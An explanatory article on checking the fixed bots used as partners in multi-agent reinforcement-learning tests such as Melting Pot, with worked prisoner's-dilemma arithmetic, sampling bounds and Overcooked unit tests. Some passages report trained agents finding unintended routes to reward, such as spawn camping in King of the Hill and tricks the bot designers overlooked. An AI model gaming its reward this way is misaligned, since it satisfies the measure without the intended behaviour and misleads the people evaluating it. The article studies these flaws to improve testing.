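# Quality control for the trained bots used as fixed partners in multi-agent tests

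## What a score against fixed partners measures

Many tests of artificial agents have them play a game with bots, which are agents that finished training before the test and do not learn during it. The tester scores only the agents under test. Quality control for the bots consists of checks that the test's designers can run before anyone relies on the scores: whether each bot behaves as its makers intended, whether any partner can do well alongside it, how it performs with partners it has not encountered before, how much it differs from the other bots, how easily a partner can exploit it, and how closely it resembles the people or machines it stands for.

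The tests come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents in a shared environment each learn by trial and error to collect more reward. Each agent learns a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Agents that learn together adapt to one another, and a group can earn high rewards through habits that only its members share. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers who never test their agents with outsiders may mistake this mutual adaptation for progress. Human volunteers could serve as the outsiders, but testing with them is slow and expensive, and their behaviour varies between sessions. A fixed bot follows the same policy with every agent it meets, so two laboratories can compare results.

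### A test in Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a suite of such tests from Google DeepMind. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues announced it in *Melting Pot* (2021) with 21 games and over 85 tests. Version 2.0 has over 50 games and over 250 tests, and a public contest used the suite in 2023. The technical paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), explains the format with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival models or will soon make up most of the traffic, so the cars have to work in both cases.

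In this format, a substrate is the game without its players: the map, objects, rules and rewards. The agents under test are the focal population, and researchers may train them in the substrate for as long as they like. The bots are the background population. A scenario combines a substrate, a background population and a number of places for each side, and researchers may use it only for testing. The focal agents can therefore learn the game before the test, but they can't train with the scenario's bots.

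Clean Up, one of the original substrates, has seven players, an apple orchard and a river. Eating an apple earns 1 point. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, and once it passes a threshold, the apples stop growing. Cleaning earns nothing, and a player has to leave the orchard to do it. In one scenario, three focal agents join four bots that clean the river and rarely eat, so the focal agents do best by eating. This is visitor mode, in which bots outnumber focal agents, and it often tests whether newcomers can pick up the local custom. In another scenario, four focal agents join three bots that eat and never clean. This is resident mode, in which focal agents are the majority, and it tests whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders. A population that relied on one member to clean during training will probably do badly, since that member may not be among the four. Some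 scenarios have equal numbers of focal agents and bots.

### The formula, and the bots' place in it

The score is the focal per-capita return: the mean total reward of the focal players in an episode, which is one complete play of the game. For a substrate M with N places, m of them focal, Leibo and colleagues define it as

R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) × Σᵢ cᵢ × E(Rᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, N

Here f is the focal population and g is the background population. The list c holds a 1 for each focal place and a 0 for each bot's place. Rᵢ is the total reward of the player in place i, and E(Rᵢ) is its average over many episodes, with new players drawn each time from f for the focal places and from g for the rest. Multiplying by cᵢ removes the bots' rewards from the sum. If three focal agents in Clean Up eat 100, 80 and 60 apples, the return for that episode is their average, 80, however many apples the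 bots ate.

The bots' rewards drop out, but g stays in the formula because the bots still act, and the next state of the game depends on what all N players do. Because a bot's policy is fixed, its history in the episode determines the probability of each of its next actions. Averaging over the bots' actions gives a rule in which the next state depends only on the current state and the focal players' actions, with the bots' memories as a hidden part of the state. This turns the N-player game into an m-player game in which the bots are part of the environment. Changing a bot therefore changes the game for the focal agents, just as changing the speed at which apples grow would.

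Two Clean Up scenarios show how small the change can be. Both have the same map and rewards, six focal agents, and one bot that cleans only while enough other players are cleaning. In the first scenario, the bot needs to see one other cleaner, so a single reliable cleaner among the six is enough. In the second, it needs to see two, so the focal agents have to keep two of their number at the river permanently. The bot then makes a third cleaner, although two are usually the most efficient number. If a focal agent counts three cleaners and returns to the orchard, which would be sensible with most partners, the bot leaves too, and the one remaining cleaner cannot keep the apples growing fast.

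A focal per-capita return depends on both the agents and the bots they are paired with, so two returns are comparable only if the bots were the same. It also doesn't measure what happens to the bots, so a focal population can raise its return in ways that harm them. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting the bots' own per-capita return as a secondary figure, since harm to the bots may be an early sign of harm to people.

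Rescaled scores still depend on the bots. Leibo and colleagues set the worst agent's return in each scenario to 0 and the best agent's to 1 so that they could compare scenarios with different ranges of reward. The worst agent is often one that acts at random, and the best is often an exploiter, an agent trained directly on the test scenario to estimate how high a score its bots allow. Changing a bot can change both of these returns, as well as the returns of every agent in between.

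### Familiar and unfamiliar partners

In self-play, an agent plays with the partners it trained with, and in cross-play, it plays with partners trained separately. The gap between the two is easiest to see in Pure Coordination, a Melting Pot substrate in which players collect resources of three colours. In its simplest form, two players who meet earn 1 point each if they have chosen the same colour and nothing otherwise. No colour is better than another. A population that settles on red during training earns the full point in self-play, but nothing when paired with a separately trained population that settled on blue. If each training run settles on a colour at random, self-play yields 1 point per meeting and cross-play averages a third of a point, even though every agent has mastered the game.

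Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with an unfamiliar partner without further training, though the agent may still watch its partner and respond within the episode. Melting Pot tests this by placing one focal agent among seven bots that all collect the same colour. The best response to a fixed partner is the policy that earns the most with it, which here means collecting the same colour as the bots. If the bots collect red, then collecting red is a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if the partner shares it.

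Self-play scores can hide large differences in how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own reward and others, called prosocial, on the reward of the whole group. In Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating pays well only if the partner cooperates too, two of the prosocial types matched their selfish counterparts in self-play but fell closer to the level of random play in the test scenarios. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the prosocial agents having practised only cooperation, which let bots that defected take advantage of them. But prosocial training helped in another game, Clean Up, where only the prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than random.

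### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

A small calculation shows how a fault in one bot can reverse a result. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the original Melting Pot payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 0. Suppose the test lasts ten rounds and the designers want a bot that cooperates in the first round, then copies its partner's previous move.

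An agent that always cooperates with this bot earns 3 in every round, or 30 in all. One that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 13 in all, so the test ranks the cooperator far ahead. If training went wrong and the bot cooperates whatever its partner does, the cooperator still earns 30, but the defector earns 40.

| Agent under test | Bot copies the partner's last move | Bot always cooperates |
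|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 |
| Always defects | 13 | 40 |
| Best response to that bot | 31 | 40 |

The best response to the copying bot is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when the bot has no later round in which to copy the defection. The best response to the faulty bot is to defect in every round. The cooperator's total is the same in both columns, so a designer who tested the bot only with cooperative partners would never notice the fault.

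Flaws in trained bots tend to be partial. If the bot answers each defection with probability q and otherwise cooperates, the steady defector can expect 40 − 27q points. That exceeds the cooperator's 30 only when q is below about 0.37. Against a bot that retaliates half the time, the cooperator would still score higher, but its lead would shrink from 17 points to 3.5. Whether a flaw matters depends on its size and on which comparison the tester wants to make.

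The real substrate is more complicated than ten simple rounds. Eight players collect "cooperate" and "defect" resources, and when two of them meet, the resources they hold determine the payoff. A player carrying three cooperate resources and one defect resource plays a mixture of 75% cooperation and 25% defection. Agapiou and colleagues added a two-player version with repeated meetings and raised the lone defector's payoff to 5, which would lift the defector's totals above to 14 and 50. In its scenarios, they name unconditional defection as the optimal strategy against a bot that typically cooperates, and cooperation as the optimal strategy against a copying bot. They add that a focal agent does not know which bot it has met. Other bots in the same substrate respond to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the episode, so an agent that defects to test whether its partner will tolerate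 it may face defection until the end. An agent that passes up the 40 points may be cautious or may not have noticed the opportunity, and one scenario alone is not enough to tell which.

### Axelrod's tournaments

A famous early tournament result also depended on the partners. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a tournament in which 14 submitted programs and a random one played 200 rounds against each other. Tit-for-tat, the copying rule in the example above, won. It was one of eight programs that never defected first. These eight scored within six points of 600 against one another, so their order depended almost entirely on the other entries, especially two that Axelrod called kingmakers. In the scores reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015), tit-for-tat took 597 points against one kingmaker, Downing, while the third-placed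 program took 158. Without Downing, the third-placed program would have won with an average of 509 to tit-for-tat's 498. When Rapoport and colleagues split the field into three groups of five, with a final among the group winners, tit-for-tat won in 11% of all possible draws. The result of Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 entries, is more robust. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues ran the surviving code 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. It stayed hard to beat as long as the original entries made up most of the field. In a field of 272 strategies, however, the best original entry was a different program, which came 16th. Tit-for-tat also won none of the 50,000 repetitions of a 176-strategy tournament in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

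### How a bot can spoil a test

Axelrod's entrants were contestants as well as partners, and nobody claimed they were a representative sample. In a fixed-partner test, the designers choose the partners themselves. Melting Pot's designers specify, train and check each bot, and a mistake at any of those stages affects every score later measured against that bot.

A bot's most obvious fault is behaving wrongly, as with the copying bot that never learned to retaliate. The scenario then tests the agents on something other than what its name describes.

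A bot can also make the task impossible. In one of Melting Pot's cooking substrates, a counter divides the kitchen and no player can finish a dish alone. If the bot on the far side never passes anything across, every partner scores zero, however skilled. The scenario looks hard, and the tester may conclude that the agents cannot cooperate.

Some bots work well with the partners they trained with but fail with unfamiliar ones. A focal agent that stands in an unusual spot, or does the usual jobs in a different order, can put such a bot in situations that never came up in training, where it may freeze or get in the way. The agent's score then falls because the bot failed to adapt, although the test is meant to detect that weakness in the agent.

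Counting the same behaviour twice distorts a suite's average scores, even when every bot works as intended. In a suite with one copying bot and one unconditional cooperator, the ten-round totals from the example average 30 for the steady cooperator and 26.5 for the steady defector. Adding a second unconditional cooperator under another name raises the defector's average to 31 and leaves the cooperator's at 30, so the defector now ranks first.

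Exploitability is harder to judge because some bots are exploitable on purpose. In some Melting Pot scenarios, for example, the right strategy is to deceive a gullible opponent. Exploitability is a problem when a bot meant to reward cooperation also rewards a trick that its designers overlooked. An agent that finds the trick, perhaps by trial and error, can then outscore one that cooperates well.

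Finally, a bot may do everything its makers asked and still not behave like the drivers it represents. The bots on a test road stand in for human drivers and other companies' cars. If the bots always give way, a fleet that forces its way in when merging will score well, and the fleet's developers won't learn how real drivers respond until the cars are on the road.

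## How the bots are built and checked for the intended behaviour

Judging whether a bot is faulty requires knowing what its designers wanted it to do. In Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues define this in a step they call specification. They then train the bot and run a short quality-control check before using it in a scenario.

### Rewards tied to events

The game software logs events, such as a player eating an apple or zapping another player (hitting it with a beam that in most of the games removes it from play for a time). An event can also depend on who took part and where it happened. A designer who wants a bot to clean the river rewards it for cleaning instead of for eating apples. This makes the bot's task much easier than the focal agents' task, because they have to learn what is worth doing from pixels and the game's ordinary reward.

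A bot can be trained with rewards for several kinds of events. In Capture the Flag, the bots earned 1 point for zapping an opponent, 2 for zapping the opposing flag carrier, 3 for returning a dropped flag to base, 5 for picking up the other team's flag and 25 for capturing it. They lost 25 when the other team captured their flag.

A bot can earn the same reward in different ways. In King of the Hill, two teams fight over an area in the centre of the map, and Leibo and colleagues trained some bots by rewarding them only for knocking out an opponent while their own team held the hill. One group of these bots learned to wait where opponents re-enter the game and zap them on arrival, known as spawn camping. A count of rewarded zaps would not distinguish camping from an ordinary defence of the hill. The difference matters to the focal team because its best reply to campers is to run straight for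 the hill and force them to return to defend it.

In Commons Harvest: Partnership, the designers needed bots to behave in a way they could not get their own agents to learn. Apples grow in rooms with two entrances, so two players have to guard one entrance each and trust each other not to strip the room bare. Leibo and colleagues penalised the bots for crossing a line of invisible tiles down the middle of each room, and the bots came to treat the line as a wall. Each half of the room then resembled a room with a single entrance, which agents already knew how to defend and harvest sustainably. A focal agent sees a partner that guards its own door and takes apples only from its own side. A check that looked only for line crossings would miss a bot that stayed on its side but guarded its door badly.

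Some bots have no special reward. The "gullible" bots in the prisoner's dilemma game learned from the ordinary reward, but they trained alongside bots that mostly cooperated or mostly defected, and so learned to seek out partners they had seen collecting "cooperate" resources. In Territory: Rooms, the bots became aggressive because they trained among others that were rewarded for aggression. No rewarded event defines the behaviour to check in such bots, so the designer has to decide what to measure.

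For Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-planting game, Agapiou and colleagues instead picked bots from a wider set that planted more green berries than the rest, or more red ones. This selection checks the bots' behaviour only relative to the rest of the set, so the bot that plants the most green berries may still plant many red ones.

### Puppets

A single reward is a poor way to describe a bot that cleans only while others are cleaning, because the bot must be able to clean, eat and switch between the two at the right time. Leibo and colleagues handle such cases with what they call a puppet. They train one network to pursue several simple goals and use a short Python script to set the current goal. Each rule in the script links an event to a behaviour, so a few lines of ordinary code produce social behaviour that looks sophisticated.

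Inside the network, the goal g becomes a list of numbers, e(g), which the network learns during training. The network also produces several component policies and mixes them:

π(a | x) = Σ_z α_z × π_z(a | x), where α = softmax(e(g))

Here x is what the bot has observed, a is an action and π_z is one of the component policies. The softmax function turns the list e(g) into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two components, and in some position the first gives a probability of 0.9 to stepping towards the river and the second gives 0.2. If the goal "clean" gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the puppet steps towards the river 76% of the time. If the goal "eat" gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the figure falls to 27%. In the real network, e(g) also feeds into the network's memory, so the components themselves can change with the goal. Softmax weights never reach exactly zero,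 so a little of the wrong behaviour can remain after the goal changes.

During training, the goal switches at random intervals, and the puppet earns reward for following the current goal. It practises changing its behaviour at arbitrary moments, for example when it is deep in the orchard and far from the river. In a test, the script may require such a change at any time, because other players' actions trigger it.

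The script can be wrong even when the network follows every goal perfectly. It has to specify how many cleaners are enough, whether the bot counts itself, and how long the bot should keep cleaning after the others stop. The *clean up* documentation page for a port of Melting Pot lists the number of other players who cleaned on the current step as one of each player's observations. A script that used only this number would send the bot away from the river whenever its partners paused for a single step.

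These details also change between versions. In the 2021 scenarios, the Clean Up bot known as a reciprocator waits for one other cleaner and its "suspicious" counterpart waits for two. In the version 2.0 scenarios of the same names, they wait for two and three, a change that is not explained in the scenario descriptions. Another pair of Clean Up bots alternates between cleaning and eating every 250 steps in the 2021 version and every 200 in version 2.0. A laboratory comparing its results with older ones therefore has to check the bots' rules as well as the scenarios' names.

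### Training among free bots

A bot that trains only with other specialists may never meet anything like a focal agent, so Leibo and colleagues add some bots to the training that are likely to learn to behave like future focal agents. In Running with Scissors, a form of rock-paper-scissors in which players first gather the objects they will play, specialists in rock, paper and scissors trained alongside "free" bots that learned from the game's true reward. The free bots usually do not appear in the final scenario.

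Free bots are a sensible precaution because many focal agents will learn from the same true reward. But free bots can only show behaviour that the designers' own algorithms learned. An agent built later by another method may behave in ways that no free bot did, and the specialist will first encounter that behaviour in the test.

### Ten to thirty episodes

Leibo and colleagues run each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, usually a mix of some that trained with the candidate and some that trained separately. They check that a bot trained to cause a certain event does cause it, and reject any that fails.

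This check is enough to catch training that clearly failed, such as a cleaner that never learned to reach the river or a defector that collects the wrong resource. It is a better check than replaying the training conditions because it uses unfamiliar partners.

Leibo and colleagues give no pass mark in the paper or its appendices, and they publish no count of rejected candidates or record of later repairs to bots. The lack of a pass mark matters because many of the bots are only roughly what their names suggest. The "unconditional cooperators" mostly collect "cooperate" resources and rarely collect "defect" ones. In Commons Harvest: Closed, some bots harvest sustainably when they control a room, though Leibo and colleagues note that they do not always do so. A reader cannot tell whether a bot that cooperated 80% of the time would have passed. The suite is open source, so other researchers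 can measure how often the bots behave as intended.

Counting events is least informative for bots that are supposed to react to others. If at least two other players are cleaning during 500 steps of a 1,000-step episode, a correct suspicious reciprocator from the 2021 version cleans during those 500 steps and eats during the rest. A broken one might clean for 500 steps chosen without regard to anyone else. Both spend the same time cleaning, so the tester has to measure how often each bot cleans when enough others are cleaning and how often it cleans when they are not. Ignoring the time it takes to walk to the river, these rates are 100% and 0% for the correct bot and about 50% each for the broken one. If the partners in the check clean all the time, the tester cannot measure the second rate.

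Grim reciprocators, the prisoner's dilemma bots that respond to defection by defecting for the rest of the episode, need an even more specific check. One kind starts defecting after its partner's first defection and another after the second, so they behave differently only between those two defections. Thirty episodes with steady cooperators would never reach that period, and thirty with steady defectors might pass through it too quickly for anyone to notice the difference.

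### What a run without faults rules out

Even when the check tests for the right thing, 30 episodes is a small sample. If a bot freezes in 10% of its episodes, independently from one to the next, the chance of seeing no freeze in n episodes is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for 10 episodes and 4% for 30. Rarer faults are much more likely to be missed.

| Share of episodes with the fault | Missed in 10 episodes | Missed in 30 episodes | Missed in 100 episodes |
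|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

If a suite has 20 candidates that each show a fault in 10% of episodes, about seven will pass a 10-episode check, but only about one will pass a 30-episode check.

A fault that never appears in n test episodes may still exist, and the usual limit on how common it could be is the 95% upper bound. This is the fault rate p at which a run of n faultless episodes would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is about 26% after 10 faultless episodes and about 9.5% after 30. It takes 59 faultless episodes to bring the bound down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

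A single fault in 30 episodes is also hard to interpret. It raises the upper bound on the bot's true fault rate to about 15%, but a designer who rejects every bot that shows one fault will reject 26% of bots whose true fault rate is only 1%. It is better to decide before the check what fault rate is acceptable, and then choose enough episodes to tell whether a bot meets it.

These figures assume that the episodes are independent samples of the conditions in the real test, which isn't true of episodes with the same few partners. Suppose one kind of partner in ten makes the bot freeze every time, and the other nine never do. A designer who runs 30 episodes with 30 randomly chosen kinds of partner has a 4% chance of missing the fault. With three kinds of partner and ten episodes each, the chance is 0.9³, or 73%, and running a thousand episodes with the same three partners would not lower it.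 If the designer misses the fault, it could appear in every episode with a focal agent that resembles the troublesome kind of partner.

The training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, raises a similar problem. Two runs with the same reward and different seeds can produce different policies, so 30 episodes with one trained bot count as only one observation of the training method. This does no harm while everyone uses the same frozen bot. If someone trains a replacement, the old result provides little evidence about the new bot, even if the reward function is identical. Changes in hardware can also matter. Agapiou and colleagues had to retune their learning algorithms when they moved training to a different hardware set-up for version 2.0.

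### Unit tests in Overcooked

Running more episodes is an inefficient way to find a fault that shows up only in an unusual situation. If the situation arises in 2% of episodes, there is a 55% chance that it will not occur in 30 episodes. A tester who can set up the situation directly will see it every time.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, took this approach with Overcooked-AI, the two-player cooking game that inspired Melting Pot's cooking substrates. Players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish for 20 shared points. Knott and colleagues had first tried testing their agents with human partners, but people's play varied so much that the tests would have needed huge samples. They borrowed the unit test from software engineering. In a unit test, a programmer writes down an awkward input and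 the output that a correct program should give.

The researchers looked for awkward cases in both the state of the kitchen and the behaviour of the partner. They brainstormed general situations, such as a finished soup left on a counter or a partner who has left the keyboard, then turned each one into concrete positions in which any human could see what the agent ought to do, with a time limit for doing it. They dropped cases where the right move was debatable. They found further cases by watching trained agents play and by playing with them in deliberately odd ways. Each test has several versions with players and objects in slightly different places, because a learned agent's behaviour can change with details that should be irrelevant.

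The result was ten kinds of test. Five concern the kitchen. In one of these, an agent holding an object it doesn't need should put it down. Three concern the partner, such as one that keeps trying to deliver a soup while the agent blocks the way. The last two require some memory, because the agent has to detect that its partner is standing still or moving at random and take over the partner's tasks. Knott and colleagues ran each agent through 50 trials and recorded how often it succeeded.

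To see whether the tests were reasonable, the researchers ran them on a hand-written planner at its most capable settings. It passed 86% of the kitchen tests, 95% of the partner tests and, despite having no memory of what its partner has done, 75% of the memory tests. An agent can evidently pass many of the memory tests without recognising what sort of partner it has, so a good score on them is weaker evidence of memory than the name suggests.

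No trained agent scored above 65% on the tests, and average reward was a poor guide to which agents did best. Knott and colleagues measured that reward with 20 partner bots that the agents had not trained with. Half were hand-written planners and half were clones, networks trained to predict human players' moves from recorded games. When agents began their training episodes from positions in recorded human games, their test scores rose in almost every category. Average reward alone would have given a designer no reason to keep this change, because it stayed level for agents trained with clones and fell for agents trained with planners.

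Agents that trained with a mixture of clones and planners earned more reward than agents that trained with clones alone, but they did about equally well on the tests. The entire gain in reward came from one of the four kitchens. The partners used to measure reward were half clones and half planners, which probably favoured agents that had trained with the same mixture. Training with 20 clones instead of one, however, improved both reward and test scores.

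### Turning the tests on the bots

Knott and colleagues designed their tests for agents that would work with people, but they also ran the tests on two of their partner bots. The results, averaged over the four kitchens, show how much a tester can miss by looking only at a bot's reward.

| Partner bot | Kitchen tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
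| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The planner earned only 8% more reward than the clones but passed almost four times as many of the kitchen tests. Knott and colleagues had chosen the clones in the table by reward, taking for each kitchen the one that earned the most when paired with the other clones. A designer who chose bots by reward would therefore have accepted a partner that fails four out of five kitchen tests.

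Using unit tests to accept or reject background bots would extend the method beyond its original purpose, and the expected results would have to match each bot's specification. The Overcooked tests reward competent, helpful play. Some of Melting Pot's cooking scenarios contain a bot that is supposed to stand still and help nobody, so it should fail nearly all of these tests. Others contain a "semi-skilled" chef, which Agapiou and colleagues took from an earlier point in the skilled chef's training, and it should score between the idle bot and the skilled chef.

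The suspicious reciprocator of 2021, which waits for two other cleaners, would need only a few tests. The tester would place it in the orchard while no one, one player or two players clean, and expect it to head for the river only when there are two. If one of the two cleaners then left, the bot should leave too. In another test, one player would clean while a second only stood in the river, to reveal whether the bot responds to players near the water rather than to cleaning. Puppets would be convenient partners because the tester can set their goals. If the bot passed all 50 trials of a test, the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation would be about 6%.

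Writing such tests can also expose problems in the specification. One Clean Up scenario in version 2.0 has two focal players and five suspicious reciprocators, but according to its description, at least three focal players must clean at the start before the bots will reciprocate. Either the description is wrong or the bots follow a different rule, and anyone writing down the expected result would notice the problem before running an episode.

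Knott and colleagues warn that even a perfect score on their unit tests would not prove an agent robust, because the tests cover only situations that somebody thought of. They were also able to drop the debatable cases, because the clear ones were enough to make their agents fail. In games where players' interests conflict, more cases will be debatable. For example, if a reciprocator's partner stops cleaning because a third player has zapped it out of the game, the rule "clean while others clean" doesn't determine whether the bot should wait for its partner to return.

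A puppet's network carries a memory of earlier steps, but that memory is blank when a tester places the bot directly in a prepared position. The bot may then act differently from one that reached the same position through several hundred steps of play. To address this, the tester can let an episode run normally for a while before arranging the situation, or find similar moments in full episodes and compare the bot's behaviour there.

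## Checking that the task can be done well with the bot

A bot can behave exactly as its designers intended and still leave its partners with little to gain, so the tester needs to estimate what score was possible before interpreting a low one. A focal agent that earns 5 points in a scenario has done nearly as well as possible if no policy could earn more than 6, but has failed if another policy could earn 500 with the same bots.

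### Two reference agents

Leibo and colleagues use the random agent and the exploiter to estimate the range of possible returns. The exploiter may train on the test scenario for up to a billion steps. In the first release of Melting Pot, every exploiter used A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and learned only from its own reward.

They then convert each agent's focal per-capita return R into a performance score by min-max normalisation:

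score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is the lowest return that any agent obtained in the scenario and R_max is the highest. Suppose the random agent gets a return of 10, the tested agent 40 and the exploiter 50. The tested agent's score is (40 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 0.75. If someone later trains a better exploiter that gets 110, the tested agent's score falls to (40 − 10)/(110 − 10), or 0.30, although neither the agent nor the bots have changed.

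Any new entrant that does better or worse than all the others changes everyone else's score in the same way.

Apart from sampling error, the best possible return with a set of bots is at least as high as the exploiter's, because the exploiter is a policy that achieved that return. A high exploiter return therefore shows that the task can be done with those bots, but a low one may only be the result of poor training. Best-response proximity, which compares an agent's return with that of the best response to the bot, has the same weakness whenever the best response is also trained.

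The exploiter can also set too high a standard for a newcomer. Against seven unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma game, the exploiter earned 55.7 and the best ordinary agent earned 30.9, giving a score of 0.54. But the exploiter had a billion steps to learn that these bots never retaliate, while a newcomer has a single episode, so some of the shortfall may be reasonable caution.

### Where the exploiters failed

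In one King of the Hill scenario, the exploiters scored −991.1 points, slightly less than the random agent's −990.6. Episodes last 1,000 steps and a team loses a point for each step in which its opponents hold the hill, so the bots held the hill almost the whole time. Agents trained with V-MPO, another general learning algorithm, scored 627.8 against the same bots without having met them before. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of learning. In self-play, an agent's opponents start out as unskilled as it is and improve alongside it, whereas an exploiter faces experts from the first step. If it loses the hill whatever it does, its reward gives it almost nothing to learn from.

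Without V-MPO in the comparison, the ordinary A3C agents would have had the highest return in that scenario, −895.0, and would have received a perfect score of 1 despite losing badly. With V-MPO included, they score 0.06.

Leibo and colleagues also cite strong opponents as the explanation for Running with Scissors, a game based on rock-paper-scissors, but their raw results suggest that strength was only part of the difficulty. The exploiters won between 0.37 and 0.39 points per episode against a bot that always played rock, and did about as well against the paper and scissors specialists. When the scenario drew one of the three specialists at random each episode, the exploiter averaged zero. It could beat each specialist separately but had not learned to find out which one it was facing. The best agent in that scenario averaged 0.06, which became a score of 1, although an agent that quickly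 identified its opponent might have earned several times as much.

Other exploiters failed because they were selfish. In a Clean Up scenario with three free-riding bots, four exploiters earned nothing because each was rewarded only for its own apples and had no reason to leave the orchard to clean. Prosocial V-MPO agents earned 28.4 each in the same scenario. Selfishness did not hurt the exploiters in the scenario where four bots do the cleaning, and they earned 722.6, compared with 380.3 for the best ordinary agents.

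In Commons Harvest: Open, where apples stop growing back once players strip a patch bare, the choice of upper bound greatly affects the scores. With two aggressive bots present, the exploiters and the ordinary A3C agents both earned 16.1, so A3C would have scored 1 if the exploiters had set the upper bound. But prosocial V-MPO agents earned 24.5. With that as the upper bound and the random agent's 10.1 as the lower, A3C scored 0.42. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards within their group would give a better upper bound in such games.

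### A random agent that scores 0.81

In the first release's Collaborative Cooking substrates, every trained population earned zero, even in self-play, and so did the random agents. The background bots could cook, so the task was possible and the learning algorithms had failed to learn it. Without the bots, the zero scores might have suggested a broken game.

The scenarios with three bots and one focal agent produced much higher returns. These are the figures for the kitchen in which players can reach every area:

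| Focal agent | Return | Score with the worst agent at 0 | Score with the random agent at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 268.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A3C | 252.2 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Random | 247.8 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| V-MPO | 161.5 | 0.00 | −4.27 |

Random agents earn nothing among themselves, so the three bots must have produced nearly all of the 247.8 points. The focal agent could help mainly by not disrupting their work, but V-MPO disrupted it. Min-max normalisation sets V-MPO's poor result to 0, which gives the random agent a misleadingly high score. The last column instead sets the random agent's return to 0, which shows that A3C added little and that V-MPO did worse than acting at random.

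The matching scenario with three focal agents and one bot, in a kitchen divided by a counter, is more informative. The exploiters earned 34.0 and no ordinary agent earned more than 0.3. One competent bot was enough to make some cooking possible, but the ordinary agents could not take part in it.

### What version 2.0 changed

In version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues kept the random agent, the normalisation and the billion training steps. Their exploiters used either ACB (a modified A3C under a new name) or OPRE (an algorithm designed for multi-agent games). The exploiters still learned only from their own rewards, and they again failed in the Clean Up scenario with free-riding bots.

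Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which an exploiter did no better than a random agent, and warn that the other agents' scores look artificially high in such cases. Five of the 16 belong to the two-player version of Running with Scissors with repeated meetings. The ACB exploiter failed in all five, so they trained an OPRE exploiter to replace it, which did well against the same bots. A tester with only the ACB result could easily have concluded that the bots were unbeatable.

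Four more are cooking scenarios with a bot that never moves. In at least one of these kitchens, according to the scenario's description, either player can carry out every step of the recipe alone, so the idle bot does not make the task impossible. A likelier cause is that the agents trained without the extra reward for intermediate steps that most research on Overcooked uses. Agapiou and colleagues describe discovering the full sequence without that reward as very hard. A planner like the one Knott and colleagues unit-tested could show how much reward one player can get alone. The suite has no scenario with an idle bot in Forced, the kitchen where neither player can serve a dish alone.

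The lower bound also caused problems. In the cooking scenarios with a skilled chef, the random agent did better than any other because it stayed out of the chef's way, while the trained agents interfered. In the two-player game Coins, each player earns 1 point for any coin but costs the other player 2 points by taking a coin of the other's colour. The random agent's return was strongly negative, while agents that ignore colour usually earn close to zero. If the random agent earned −100, an agent that always defects 0 and the exploiter 20, the defector would score 0.83. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate, despite their high scores. An agent that simply takes every coin would be a more useful lower bound in this game than a random one.

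### Reading the three returns together

The raw returns of the random agent, the exploiter and the tested agent are more useful side by side than the single normalised score.

| Random agent and exploiter | Tested agent | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter far higher | Close to the exploiter | The task can be done with these bots, and the agent does it about as well as the exploiter |
| Exploiter far higher | Close to the random agent | The task can be done, but this agent can't do it |
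| Both low | Far higher than both | The task can be done, and the exploiter's training failed |
| Both low | Also low | Either the bots make the task impossible or all the training failed |
| Both high | Also high | The bots earn most of the reward whatever their partner does |
| Any | Below the random agent | The agent gets in the bots' way, or the bots take advantage of it |

Territory: Rooms fits the second row. With eight aggressive bots, the random agent scored 1.8, the best ordinary agent 27.3 and the exploiter 273.4. The ordinary agents can fairly be criticized for their low scores, because the exploiter did much better with the same bots. The prisoner's dilemma scenario with bots that stop cooperating after a single defection is closer to the first row, with returns of 5.4, 32.9 and 36.8 in the same order. The exploiter and the best ordinary agent could still both be missing a better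 policy there.

When all three returns are low, the tester cannot tell from the scores whether the bot is unplayable or training failed. This nearly happened in Commons Harvest: Closed. In its scenario with twelve aggressive bots, the A3C exploiters and the random agent both earned 0.0. Ordinary A3C agents, which used the same algorithm but trained only with one another, earned 44.0, and V-MPO agents earned 81.2. If the tester had run only the exploiters, the scenario would have looked impossible to do well in.

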